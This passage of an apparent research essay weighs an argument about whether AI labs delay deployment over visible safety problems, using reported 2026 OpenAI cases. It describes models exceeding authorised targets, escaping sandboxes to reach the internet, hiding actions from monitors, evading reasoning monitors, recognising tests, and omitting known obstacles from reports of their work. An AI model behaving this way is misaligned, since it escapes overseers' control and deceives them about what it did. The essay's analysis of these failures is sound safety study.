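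This supports Dai's first premise, because the company gave up time and money over a problem it could see. But the problem had to become very visible first, since OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs and stopped only after its agents had attacked another company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" and of preparing for other developers to reach the same point (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

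The pause also reveals a gap in Dai's argument, which was about deployment, whereas the agents did their damage during a test. A commenter had warned that a disaster could begin during testing or even training, before any decision about release. A leader who delays deployment but continues training therefore removes only part of the danger.

OpenAI's next release fits the second premise. The company built a new test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The company cited the result when it launched Astra in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had already said that the model's hacking ability was at a critical level and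 required stronger safeguards. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have delayed the launch if Astra had gone beyond its target 20% of the time.

Later that month a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It then had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangements, which include offline training environments.

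This case is the closest match to Dai's account. The company waited while it could see a fault and started again once the fault appeared fixed, but it had fixed only the containment. Keeping models off the internet does not make them less inclined to look for a way onto it, though a leader who sees only that the escapes have stopped may think it does.

Outsiders have not confirmed all of the repairs either. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both groups it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but that neither had verified this.

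### One release cancelled and another approved

In late September OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. The decision came shortly before the company's developer conference, where it has often presented new products (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

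This is the best evidence for the first premise. The model failed OpenAI's own tests before its public release, and no outsider had forced the company to act on it. The failures were also forms of misalignment, not just weak security.

The next release is evidence for the opposite view. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the safety findings. GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this fault on a page headed "Blocker Deception". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra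 did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

OpenAI released the models while it was still investigating the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It had also found in early tests that the models were easier to jailbreak, so it adjusted which requests they refuse.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because it gave poor accounts of its work, then released GPT-6.2, which was worse in a similar respect than GPT-6, the version already on sale. GPT-6.2 may still have been much more honest than GPT-6.1, since the published comparison is with GPT-6. Even so, the company did not wait until the problem was solved. It seems to tolerate some level of misbehaviour and hold back only models that exceed it.

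This kind of tolerance limits Dai's argument. Suppose a company will release a model if it misreports its work less than 5% of the time. Research that cuts the rate from 8% to 4% brings the release forward, but research that cuts it from 4% to 1% makes the model safer without bringing the release forward.

The delays were also short. On the curve used earlier, bringing deployment forward from year 7 by 11 days would lower the chance of solving the illegible problem by about 0.15 percentage points, and bringing it forward by two months would lower it by about 0.8 points. The chance would fall by 13 points only if leaders were willing to delay deployment for years. They might delay a clearly more dangerous model that long, but nothing OpenAI did in 2026 shows that they would.

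Companies' statements about slowing down are weaker evidence than their actions, because each company has a strong reason not to slow down alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called for slower development in September. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes an earlier OpenAI report, which warned that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

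### When one fix makes another problem worse

The alignment researcher John Wentworth shares Dai's suspicion of work on legible problems, but for a different reason. He thinks the ways people make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and he is not very worried about early deployment. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As with AI-written research, training on people's approval may remove only the faults they notice.

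GPT-6.1 Astra shows how such a trade-off could arise. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, but more willing to carry on without permission and to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles and still respect its limits. In July, OpenAI had described the same pattern in an internal model. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out of its sandbox.

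OpenAI caught the problem in GPT-6.1 because it tested for both faults. If persistence had made the model worse in a way that nobody measured, the company would have seen only an improvement. The rise in evaluation awareness makes such a hidden decline harder to rule out. Astra's perfect score on the test inspired by Hugging Face could reflect a real fix, or it could partly reflect the model's ability to tell when it is being tested.

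Wentworth's worry would apply even if Dai's first premise were false and leaders did not wait. A researcher who accepts Dai's argument might leave a legible problem alone, but one who accepts Wentworth's could still work on it if they checked what else the remedy changed. OpenAI plans to look for the root cause of GPT-6.1's faults and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. If its graders can recognise the correct behaviour only when a model reports honestly on its work, that training could reward better concealment instead.
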